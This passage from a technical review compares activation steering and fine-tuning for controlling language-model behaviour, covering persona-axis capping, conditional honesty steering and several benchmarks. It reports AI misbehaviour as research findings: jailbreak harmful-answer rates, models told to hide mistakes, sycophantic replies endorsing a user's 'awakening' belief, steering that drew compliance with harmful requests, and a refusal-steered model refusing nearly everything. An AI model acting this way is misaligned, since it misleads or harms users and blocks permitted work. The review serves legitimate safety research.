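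*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B that fits this. While the model processed the user's words, its position on the axis hardly depended on the character it had been replying in. The character seems to be active only while the model writes, so the model has to re-establish it in each reply, possibly from stored activations of earlier replies.

A model's position predicts harmful answers only moderately well. When Lu and colleagues followed a role-play turn with a harmful question, the correlation between the model's position and its rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained 15 to 27% of the variation. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. However, harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end, which is the main reason to keep a model there.

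Fifteen turns may also be too few to see drift in technical work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. Summarising the session to save space didn't reliably reset the drift, but inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's usual tone. This method is an obvious baseline for any steering method because it doesn't require access to activations, though it may restore the model's tone without restoring its judgement.

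### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' remedy is activation capping. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the limit. If the projection is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is lower, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ. Despite the name, this cap is a floor.

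Let v be (0.6, 0.8) and τ be 5. The activation (5, 5) has a projection of 3 + 4 = 7, so capping leaves it unchanged. The activation (1, 3) has a projection of 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, which is 2 below τ, so capping adds 2v and gives (2.2, 4.6), whose projection is 5. Constant steering with α = 2 would make the same correction but would also raise the first activation's projection from 7 to 9. The difference between the two projections would therefore stay at 4, while capping reduces it to 2.

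Lu and colleagues tested capping on only two models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and applied it to every token, including those in the prompt. Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 responses, and note that the average default response lies at about the same point. This is puzzling, because it would put about three quarters of the responses above the default average, yet nearly all of them came from prompts for other characters or traits, and most of those should lie below it. The percentile may be counted down from the assistant end. Either way, if the limit is close to the default average, many ordinary responses probably fall below it and are shifted slightly. Capping is then less selective than a rule that changes only abnormal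 states.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised a few of these scores slightly, but changing the software library alone moved scores by 2 to 3%, so small differences are weak evidence of a real change.

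These jailbreaks drew harmful answers from the three unmodified models 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, so a 60% reduction from capping would still leave a rate of roughly 26 to 35%. Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to only 0.5 to 4.5% of the questions.

The jailbreak test also consists of a system prompt and a single question, so it doesn't measure stability over a conversation. The evidence for such stability comes from four case studies. In one, a user came to believe Qwen was awakening, and the unmodified model replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. In two others, a distressed user was withdrawing from other people. The unmodified models encouraged this, whereas the capped ones suggested contact with others.

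These examples are encouraging, but Lu and colleagues replayed user messages originally written in response to the unmodified model. A real user might have reacted differently to the capped replies. A better test would apply capping to all the simulated therapy and philosophy conversations, with a user who responds to what the capped model writes.

A limit calibrated in English may not suit other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured the position of Qwen3-32B's default character in 31 languages. Only the English position was above the English limit. Capping would alter the model's ordinary replies in the other 30 languages, most strongly in those with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues measured only the positions, so we don't know whether capping would make the replies worse.

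The direction seems to transfer between languages better than the limit does. The English axis has a cosine similarity of 0.911 with the Spanish axis but only 0.378 with the Swahili one. Yet when Yoo and colleagues steered the model in nine languages, using each language's own axis instead of the English one changed the rate of harmful answers by only about two percentage points. Recalibrating the limit for each language probably matters more than finding a new axis.

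### Correcting only the misaligned activations

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared constant and conditional steering on the same models in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They used system prompts to tell Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B to hide their mistakes or be dismissive of distressed users, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

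For each trait, they trained a linear classifier to separate activations from good and bad replies. This gives a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m between the two groups. With ρ = ⟨h, v⟩ as the activation's position, the two conditional methods leave h alone if ρ is at least m, and otherwise replace it with

- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP): h + (s − ρ)v, which moves the activation to a fixed target s
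- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP): h + 2α(m − ρ)v, which moves it across the boundary by an amount that depends on how far it was on the wrong side.

StTP would be the same as capping if the target s were the boundary. The table shows where each method moves three activations if the boundary is 0.

| Position before | Adding 4 to everything | Capping at 0 | StTP with a target of 4 | StMP with α = 4 |
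|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 0 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike capping, StTP and StMP can push two similar activations apart. StTP moves an activation just below the boundary to 4 but leaves one just above it unchanged. This doesn't matter much for restoring honesty, but it could make a model more sensitive to small changes in wording.

The next table shows Llama's results at each method's chosen setting. A language model scored honesty, compassion and coherence from 0 to 100, and MMLU accuracy is in per cent.

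| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 82.2 | 81 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | | 25 | 88 | |
| Constant addition | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| StTP | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

Constant addition lowered MMLU scores by 7 to 13 points, so a larger and newer model can still be damaged. StMP avoided most of that loss but restored less of the behaviour, closing 55% of the honesty gap compared with 74% for constant addition. A weaker constant vector would also have done less damage, so part of StMP's advantage may reflect a gentler intervention. Comparing the methods at the same level of honesty would settle this. The compassion results are closer to such a comparison, because StTP scored only 3 points lower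 than constant addition on compassion, with better coherence and an MMLU score about 3 points higher.

The exception is StTP on honesty, which lost 16 MMLU points, more than constant addition did. Herbster and colleagues explain that on Llama, activations from ordinary questions often lie below the honesty boundary, so StTP treats them as dishonest. The size of the correction must have made this worse, because they set the target 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply. StMP barely moves activations near the boundary, so the same misclassification does less harm. How selective a conditional method is depends on its threshold, as Yoo and colleagues' results for capping also suggest.

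The methods differed more over several turns. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 conversations of five turns about concealed failures, and 40 conversations of ten turns with a distressed user. All three methods restored the desired trait throughout. In the longer conversations, however, replies became steadily less coherent with constant addition but stayed coherent with StTP and StMP. With constant addition, the share of four-word sequences that were repeats within a reply rose from about 4% at the start to about 18% by the ninth turn, while StMP showed no such rise. The model's earlier replies are part of its input, so small faults that constant addition introduces in each reply can build up.

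More than half of the gain in honesty depended on steering the prompt as well as the reply. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that Llama generated, honesty under StTP was 42 instead of 77. Compassion depended much less on steering the prompt, and still reached 62 with all three methods. Honesty steering therefore probably works largely by weakening the harmful instruction as the model processes it. Drift caused by a user's distress involves no such instruction, so steering may affect it differently.

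The honesty vector also worked on a Llama model deliberately made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The model's score on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with StTP and 74.6% with StMP. The vector came from the model before the harmful fine-tuning, so a developer may not need to make a new one after every round of training. Steering corrected overall behaviour less well than honesty, reducing the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to about 21–24%.

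Checking each activation against a threshold adds almost no time. Llama took 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.6 and 61.3 with the three methods.

### Comparisons with fine-tuning

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Herbster and colleagues compare their methods with supervised fine-tuning on the same target. Tang and colleagues use fine-tuning to create the unwanted traits, not to remove them. So none of the three groups tested whether fine-tuning would keep a model's character more stable than capping or StMP.

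Two other studies compare fine-tuning with constant steering, but as ways to give a model a new character. Feng and colleagues report average scores of 9.60 for steering and 9.61 for supervised fine-tuning on PersonalityBench, which tests how well a model expresses a given personality. If the scale ends at 10, as these scores suggest, both methods score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish them.

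Maiya and colleagues compared fine-tuning with steering as ways to give a model a character, such as sarcastic or loving. They tested 11 characters on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, they trained adapters with direct preference optimisation followed by SFT. They then told the models to drop any role-play and checked whether a classifier could still recognise the character. Fine-tuning did best on average, while steering did well on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. A language model also judged the fine-tuned replies more coherent than the steered ones in 78 to 94% of comparisons.

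That judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the example replies for the first stage of fine-tuning. It may have given higher scores to text that resembled its own, so human ratings would be more convincing. The gap in coherence is still large and is consistent with what Herbster and colleagues found about constant vectors.

Maiya and colleagues ran only one test over more than one turn, and it didn't include steering. They had the original model write a first reply in its usual voice, then asked the trained model to continue. The classifier scored 0.86 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, at recognising the trained character in the second reply, so the character returned even after a reply that didn't show it. The best evidence that fine-tuning can help in longer conversations comes from Gautam and colleagues, whose training on calm replies stopped Gemma 3 27B from sounding distressed after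 20 rejections. Training Qwen 3 32B in a similar way, on good replies to the conversations in which it drifts, would allow a direct comparison with capping.

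## Steering against fine-tuning on other behaviours

Fine-tuning beat the head edit on most of the Llama 2 consistency tests, but comparisons on other behaviours have had mixed results. One of the broadest, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is from a different group than the head edit and tested 23 methods on two models. Fine-tuning did far better than plain mean-difference vectors, but the best trained steering methods at least matched it, and a simple instruction in the prompt was hard to beat. Three smaller studies report that steering outperforms fine-tuning.

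These studies mostly measure how strongly a model shows a behaviour, not whether its answers agree across different wordings of a question. They are therefore evidence about steering and fine-tuning in general, but only indirect evidence about consistency.

### What SteerScope measures

The SteerScope benchmark tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept into its replies. If the concept were sailing and the user asked how to boil an egg, a good reply would explain how and also mention sailing. The 500 concepts come from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 pairs of replies, one with the concept and one without, which makes 144 labelled examples. The tests used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

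GPT-4o-mini scores each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept. A method's concept gain is the rise in this score over the unmodified model. The same judge scores fluency and relevance to the user's request, and any fall in these counts as a side effect. Nine further measures come from standard tests of knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias (two measures), compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The composite side effect is

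(1/11) Σ (score before − score after) / range of the scale,

with the sign reversed for measures where lower is better. Suppose steering lowers MMLU accuracy from 60 to 50% and fluency from 1.8 to 1.6. Each is a loss of a tenth of the scale, so if nothing else changes, the composite is 0.2/11, or about 0.02. A composite of 0.10 therefore means a good deal of damage, spread over many abilities or very severe in a few.

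A second summary score, Overall, comes from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues. It is the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency, and a zero on any of the three makes it zero. A fluent reply that clearly expresses the concept but is only loosely relevant scores 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. AxBench found that prompting controlled models best, followed by fine-tuning, and that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines. It checked for side effects only on relevance and fluency.

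The judge's scores are a rough measure. In a small check for AxBench, they correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as well as the human raters agreed with one another (0.57).

### Prompting, fine-tuning and trained vectors

Some newer steering methods beat prompting on the AxBench score. The strongest in SteerScope, A-PSR, is trained to reproduce the effect of a prompt. It adds a trained vector at every layer, and a trained gate sets the vector's strength for each token. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised the Overall score by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for prompting.

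That lead disappears when the comparison includes all eleven side effects. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects. A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. The composite weights all eleven measures equally, which is arbitrary, so Yang, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. Another method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects in fewer than 0.2% of them. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, this happened in about 11% of cases on the 2B model and 8% on the 9B model.

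The study's main claim is about prompting, but its figures for transfer between languages allow a more direct comparison with fine-tuning. In the table below, concept gain and loss of relevance are for English prompts. Retention is the gain in the Overall score on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts divided by the gain on English prompts, so a value of 1 means the effect carries over fully.

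| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Loss of relevance, 2B | Retention, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Loss of relevance, 9B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| SFT | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

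Both kinds of fine-tuning had a much larger effect than a plain mean-difference vector, so fine-tuning's advantage over the simplest form of steering extends beyond consistency. A-PSR had an even larger effect. On the 9B model, its replies were about as relevant as LoRA's and expressed the concept far more strongly. This agrees with the results for LoFiT on Llama 2, where training the vectors mattered more than whether the method changed activations or weights.

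The SFT row is the least certain. To save computing time, the researchers fine-tuned on only 20 concepts, of which 13 on the 2B model and 15 on the 9B model were suitable for the language test. The other methods had 50. SFT's retention was low on the 2B model because it expressed concepts more weakly in the other languages than in English (0.88 compared with 1.17), while its loss of relevance was the same. With so few concepts, a handful that translate badly could explain the low retention.

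The choice of layer may also have made plain vectors less effective. All the single-layer methods steered layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model but halfway through the 9B model. The single-layer version of PSR raised the Overall score by 0.32 on the 2B model and 0.93 on the 9B model, while the all-layer version did well on both. The mean-difference vector might also have worked better at a layer nearer the middle of the 2B model.

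### Three studies in which steering wins

*Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) makes a steering vector automatically from any set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The model first answers the training questions. In one version, the vector is the average activation for questions it got right minus the average for questions it got wrong. Another version uses only the questions it got wrong and subtracts the activation for the model's own answer from the activation for the correct one.

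They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, using the chat model Vicuna-7B. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9 points. The paper's introduction gives the gain from steering as 22 points, but its appendix gives 22 points as the steered model's lead over the fine-tuned model. The appendix figures are consistent with each other, since steering the fine-tuned model added 27 points and left it 5 points above the steered original. If the appendix is right, steering improved on the original model by about 31 points. Fine-tuning before steering made no reliable difference.

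Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) compared several steering methods with a LoRA adapter in *Don't Lose Focus*. Their own method, SKOP, limits how far a steering vector can draw a model's attention away from important tokens. The table gives the score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, and the average score on four tests of instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics. That average covers models steered towards four behaviours, including truthfulness.

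| Method | TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | Other tests, Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA, Gemma 9B | Other tests, Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 46.1 | 59.6 | 67.5 | 57.0 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| CAA | 76.8 | 20.3 | 79.3 | 21.7 |
| Steering of attention queries | 66.1 | 26.6 | 75.7 | 24.8 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 | 74.8 | 50.0 |

SKOP beat LoRA on both counts in both models. The two plain steering methods were more truthful than LoRA but did more damage elsewhere.

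In the third study, Hsu and colleagues test contextual steering, which varies the strength of a fixed direction depending on the current activation. The next table gives average accuracy over ten tasks, such as translating, writing C++ code and reasoning step by step, when the prompt doesn't mention the task. ReFT trains low-rank changes to the activations, so it is a form of trained steering, although Hsu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning.

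| Model | Fixed strength | Contextual | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 |

Contextual steering had the best average on three of the four models, though its lead over LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B is too small to be meaningful with 50 test prompts per task. On the smallest model, both trained baselines did better than contextual steering. Steering with a fixed strength did worse than LoRA on all four models.

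Contextual steering's whole lead over LoRA on the 70B model comes from two of the ten tasks. On writing in needlessly complex words, contextual steering scored 74 and LoRA 20, and on adding a personal summary, they scored 81 and 20. On the other eight tasks, LoRA averaged 92.4 and contextual steering 91.1. The same two tasks produce nearly all of the lead on Qwen. The averages exclude an eleventh task, getting the model to comply with harmful requests, because LoRA and ReFT succeeded at most 2% of the time, while contextual steering succeeded 65 to 88% of the time.

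### How well the researchers tuned the baselines

All three studies searched harder for a good steering method than for a good fine-tuning recipe. Cui and Chen searched many layers and strengths for each steering vector, but their fine-tuned model was a public checkpoint that someone else had trained on TruthfulQA. They say they are not claiming that steering beats fine-tuning on other tasks.

Luo and colleagues tried one LoRA configuration, which changed only the query and key weights, and they describe it as a reference point, not an exhaustive comparison. The adapter cut Llama's score on school mathematics problems from 75.2% to 29.0%, and it did more damage when trained on more examples. When Yin and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on truthfulness data for Llama 2, general knowledge scores fell by only about one point. The models and tests differ, but a gap this large suggests a problem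 with how Luo and colleagues trained their adapter.

SKOP also used data that the adapter lacked. It identified which tokens matter from 4,000 ordinary examples drawn from four datasets, and a quarter of them came from a mathematics dataset that was later used as a test. A developer worried about side effects could add such examples to the adapter's training set too. The overlap with the mathematics test explains only part of SKOP's lead, because when the examples came from a single dataset, its average on the other tests still ranged from 42.7 to 52.4, well above LoRA's 34.2.

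SteerScope treated the methods more evenly, but it still tried most steering methods at 14 strengths and used the test data to pick the best one. Prompting, LoRA and SFT had one setting each. Because this favoured steering, its failure to beat prompting is more convincing, but A-PSR's lead over fine-tuning is less convincing.

The fine-tuning runs in SteerScope were also short. On the 2B model, SFT made eight passes over 72 examples in batches of 72, so it updated the weights eight times if the run used one GPU. LoRA made 48 updates under the same assumption. A-PSR made 15 passes and updated its parameters after every example, for a total of more than a thousand updates. SFT's eight updates produced a large effect, but a longer run at a lower learning rate might have kept the replies more relevant.

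### Small training sets and small files

Steering looks best when examples are scarce, as with the ten completions per task that Hsu and colleagues used. They restricted LoRA to rank 1, but this seems to have mattered less, since higher ranks were not consistently better. The steering methods also used up to 200 prompts, labelled for whether they contain the concept, to find the direction. Such labels are much easier to produce than written completions, which is a practical advantage. The extra prompts may also explain why LoRA did so badly on the two tasks, since a writing style is hard to infer from ten samples.

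SteerScope tested smaller training sets. The next table shows the gain in the Overall score with 24 labelled examples per concept and with the full 144. The two sets of figures come from tests with different prompts and sampling settings, so only large differences matter.

| Method | 2B, 24 examples | 2B, 144 examples | 9B, 24 examples | 9B, 144 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
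| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| SFT | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Mean difference | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

With the smaller set of 24 examples, LoRA lost most of its effect on the 9B model and fell below the mean-difference vector, which kept more than half of its effect. On the 2B model, LoRA did better than the mean-difference vector, which had almost no effect. So a shortage of data favours steering over fine-tuning only if the vector works in the first place. HyperSteer, which held up well on the 9B model, trains one shared network to produce vectors for all concepts, so the examples for one concept can help with the others.

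On the 2B model, SFT was also the method most sensitive to which 24 examples it was given. Its gain for a given concept had an average standard deviation of 0.16 across random selections, compared with 0.12 for A-PSR and 0.04 for the mean difference. However, the mean-difference vector had almost no effect, so its gain couldn't vary much.

For multiple-choice behaviours, Cui and Chen varied the training set from 12 to 2,400 questions and found that accuracy rose only gradually. An average difference stabilises after a few examples, and more data can't make a single vector more expressive. Fine-tuning can keep using new examples, so studies with thousands of training examples would test the gap between the two methods better than any of these.

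Steering vectors also take up little storage. Cui and Chen put a vector for a 7B model at under 10 kB, which fits 4,096 numbers of two bytes each (8 kB), and a typical adapter at about 50 MB, or 5,000 times as much. A developer with a thousand behaviours would need 10 MB for the vectors and 50 GB for the adapters. The difference matters on a phone, or when a server has to switch behaviours between requests, though 50 GB isn't much for a data centre.

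The 5,000-fold difference in size applies only when a single constant vector is compared with a fairly large adapter. Most of the difference disappears with more capable steering methods. Contextual steering stores two vectors for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, which take up about 0.5 MB, while the rank-1 LoRA adapter in the same study takes up about 1.2 MB.

The same goes for time. Cui and Chen's method takes about 100 seconds to run in full on 4,000 questions. With Qwen2.5 7B, however, Hsu and colleagues needed an average of 3,623 seconds per task to find one good fixed strength, because the model had to write and grade new replies at every candidate strength. Training the contextual version took 168 seconds. LoRA should take a similar time, because it trains on the same ten completions with the same objective.

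### When side effects count

Whether steering or fine-tuning performs better can depend on what else a study measures. In their TruthfulQA comparison, Cui and Chen measured only performance on TruthfulQA. They tested forgetting separately, on three other models, where the vectors for TruthfulQA lowered MMLU accuracy by 13 points on average and the vectors against sycophancy lowered it by 21. The vectors for most other tasks had a negligible effect. The large losses came from high steering strengths, and limiting the strength to 5 reduced the average loss for the two tasks to 9 points. Cui and Chen report no forgetting results for the fine-tuned model.

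The sycophancy result is also odd because the models reached perfect accuracy with very few training examples, and different kinds of vector often gave identical gains. A vector could achieve this without reducing sycophancy if the right option always had the same letter or the same wording. A strong push towards one letter would also explain the fall in MMLU accuracy. Repeating the test with shuffled options would rule this out. Without answer options, the gain on TruthfulQA shrank to between 1 and 3 points, although those tests used only a few settings, at unusually early layers.

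Luo and colleagues avoided this problem in their multiple-choice test by putting each pair of answers in random order and averaging over three orders. On Llama 3.1 8B, SKOP scored 84.2%, LoRA 75.0% and the unmodified model 72.0%. On Gemma the scores were much closer, at 86.4%, 83.9% and 83.5%. Steering's advantage on TruthfulQA therefore seems real, at least over this adapter.

Luo and colleagues also offer an explanation of why steering damages other abilities. An attention head compares a query vector q with a key vector k for each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens with the highest scores. If one adds a steering vector r to the query with strength λ, the score of token j changes by

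λ (r · k_j) / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors. A change that is the same for all tokens has no effect, because attention depends only on differences between scores. What matters is r · (k_j − k_i) for two tokens j and i.

Suppose an important token has the key (2, 1), an unimportant one has (0, 1), and r is (−1, 2). Leaving out the constants, steering adds −2 + 2 = 0 to the important token's score and 2 to the unimportant token's, so attention shifts to the unimportant token. SKOP removes the part of r that lies along the difference between the keys, (2, 0), which leaves (0, 2). This raises both scores by 2, so the balance between the tokens doesn't change. SKOP does this only in the 20% of heads where the problem is worst.

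This shift makes a model overlook facts in its prompt. With plain steering towards power-seeking, Llama answered that a mathematics problem didn't give the price of a pizza when it did. An experiment on the worst attention heads supports the explanation, since the part of the vector that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the gain in truthfulness but 21% of the damage to other abilities. Attention doesn't explain all the damage, because steering the residual stream also changes keys, values and feed-forward networks, and SKOP doesn't apply there.

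The damage grows with the length of the text. Luo and colleagues steered Llama to put its replies in quotation marks while it searched for a fact in a long document. At 16,000 tokens, the unmodified model found the fact 97.8% of the time, compared with 72.6% under plain query steering and 88.2% under SKOP. They didn't run LoRA on this test.

Training doesn't prevent side effects either. When Hsu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 70B towards refusing toxic requests, the contextual method's accuracy on MMLU questions fell by 88 points from 92%. LoRA lost 34 points and fixed-strength steering only 6. All three methods refused 98 to 100% of the toxic requests, so a developer who looked only at the target behaviour wouldn't have noticed any difference. Ten examples of refusal most likely taught the contextual method to refuse nearly everything. The smaller models lost much less or even gained accuracy,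 but the 70B result goes against the paper's conclusion that contextual steering avoids the severe losses of LoRA and ReFT.

### Drawing out an ability the model already has

Steering does best on behaviours that a model can already produce. Cui and Chen's method improved results on all 15 tests of bias, morality and alignment. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, it helped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B every time but had little or no reliable effect on the other two models. One would expect this pattern if a constant vector mainly corrects general biases.

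This would also explain why so many of the comparisons that steering wins use TruthfulQA, including the original one with inference-time intervention. A model often already has the information it needs to avoid the misconceptions that the test targets, so a general shift away from the familiar answer helps with many questions at once.

Most of the tasks Hsu and colleagues tested were also ones the model could already do when asked. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 33.6% on the ten tasks when the prompt didn't mention the task, and 86.8% with a plain instruction. Contextual steering achieved almost exactly the same average as the plain instruction, without any instruction in the prompt.

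An experiment with random directions is stronger evidence for the same point. Hsu and colleagues replaced the steering direction at each layer of Qwen with a random one and trained only the rule that sets its strength. Average accuracy over all eleven tasks was 72.4%, compared with 86.5% for the proper direction and 32.0% for a random direction with a fixed strength. Ten examples and a random direction can't teach a model to write C++ or translate into Chinese, so they must be triggering abilities it already has.

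A model may have an ability that steering fails to elicit. On the translation task, Llama 3.2 1B scored 46% with a plain instruction but only 8% with contextual steering, while LoRA reached 57% and ReFT 66%. On step-by-step arithmetic, the scores were 56% with the instruction, 28% with contextual steering and 60% with ReFT. Steering can also work better than a prompt. When asked to make a text more positive, the same model succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 77% under contextual steering and 86% after LoRA training, so a weak response to a prompt doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

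## How far the transparency of steering goes

Yang and colleagues accept that their head edit performs worse than fine-tuning, but they consider it more transparent because fine-tuning treats the model as a "black box". Transparency can mean that a developer can see exactly what an intervention changes, confine it to known components, undo it, learn what caused the fault, or predict what else will change. Steering makes the first three possible by construction, but there is much weaker support for the claims that it explains the fault or has predictable side effects, which depend on evidence.

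### Seeing, confining and undoing the change

If all 25 edited components are attention heads, the head edit consists of 3,200 numbers, a list of heads and a strength. Anyone can read these numbers and calculate exactly what the edit adds to each head. Full fine-tuning, by contrast, can change all 7 billion weights of the same model. But one can't tell from these 3,200 numbers how the edit affects the model's answers. On RobustMRPC, for example, it may only make the model say "yes" more often.

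A steering vector is confined only at the point where it enters the model. Adding one to a head in layer 11 also changes the input to every later layer, and even a very compact edit can act through many components. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines edits to a model's internal record of its current state, in two tasks based on the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈. One or two directions out of 3,584 were enough to make the edit. In the Q₈ task, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the D₈ task, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and a route of four connections accounted for 68.7%.

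Developers can also confine weight changes to specific parts of a model. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering vectors into weight changes for individual attention heads and feed-forward neurons. The best settings for safety and truthfulness mainly changed a small number of heads, while those for more efficient reasoning changed neurons across many layers. A developer can inspect a list of the edited heads and neurons as easily as a list of steered heads.

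Some methods other than steering are also easy to undo. Ostermann and colleagues rate prompting, LoRA and other adapters as reversible too, and full fine-tuning as hard to reverse. A developer can weaken a LoRA adapter gradually by computing with W + sBA and lowering s from 1 to 0. Switching off steering or an adapter mid-conversation leaves the earlier replies in the prompt, where they can still influence the model.

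### Looking for the cause of a fault

A probe's accuracy shows only that a component's activations correlate with whether the model's answers agree. Yang and colleagues assume that such a component also helps to cause the disagreement, but a head might encode that a film review is lukewarm without influencing the answer. They leave the causal mechanisms to future work, and their main evidence for the chosen heads is that editing those heads worked better than editing random components.

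Earlier work on factual knowledge had already cast doubt on this kind of inference. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined causal tracing, the method that led Kevin Meng and colleagues to edit facts in the middle layers. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence until the model loses the fact, then restores the original activations in a few layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this recovers:

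(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised).

For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect for those layers would be 0.5, because half of the lost probability was recovered.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to overwrite each one at different layers. The tracing effect, which is meant to show where the model stores a fact, barely helped predict where edits would succeed. Its correlation with edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual layer, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

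ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer the researchers tested except the last, which left little variation in success for causal tracing to explain. They also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. If so, causal tracing may correctly show where a model stores a fact without showing where best to change it.

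Wang and Veitch (2025) ran a similar test on attention heads in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They repeated inference-time intervention, the method behind the head edit, on the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. Using the usual difference between averages, they edited either the 16 heads with the most accurate probes or one of 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the probe-chosen heads gave far better scores for truthful and informative answers than editing random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

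They then asked how well each set of heads could do with the best possible edit. To find it, they trained a rank-one weight change on pairs of true and false answers, with a method similar to DPO. If o contains the outputs of all heads in a layer and W is the matrix that passes them on, the change adds

(a · o) W b

to the layer's output. Training determines the vectors a and b. The vector b acts as a steering vector and is zero outside the chosen heads, while a · o sets its strength for each input. If a is (0.5, 0) and o is (4, 1), the strength is 2.

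With these trained edits, the 16 probe-chosen heads did about as well as training all the heads. Random sets of 16 heads often did just as well, so this result is weak evidence that the probe-chosen heads control truthfulness. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them matched training all the heads, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

Wang and Veitch's edits are less local than they seem. They restrict where b adds something, but a still takes input from every head in the layer, so an edit to a single head can use information from all 32. LoFiT's trained constants can't do this, and with them, probe-chosen heads did somewhat better than random ones. Still, the large advantage of probe-chosen heads in the first test evidently came mostly from how Wang and Veitch computed the vectors. They used the difference between averages, which may be little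 more than noise in a head whose probe is inaccurate.

This also applies to the random components that Yang and colleagues edited. Accuracy may have dropped because averaging produces poor vectors for those components, rather than because the components are irrelevant. Training a vector for each set of components would make the comparison fairer.

### Readable information that has no effect

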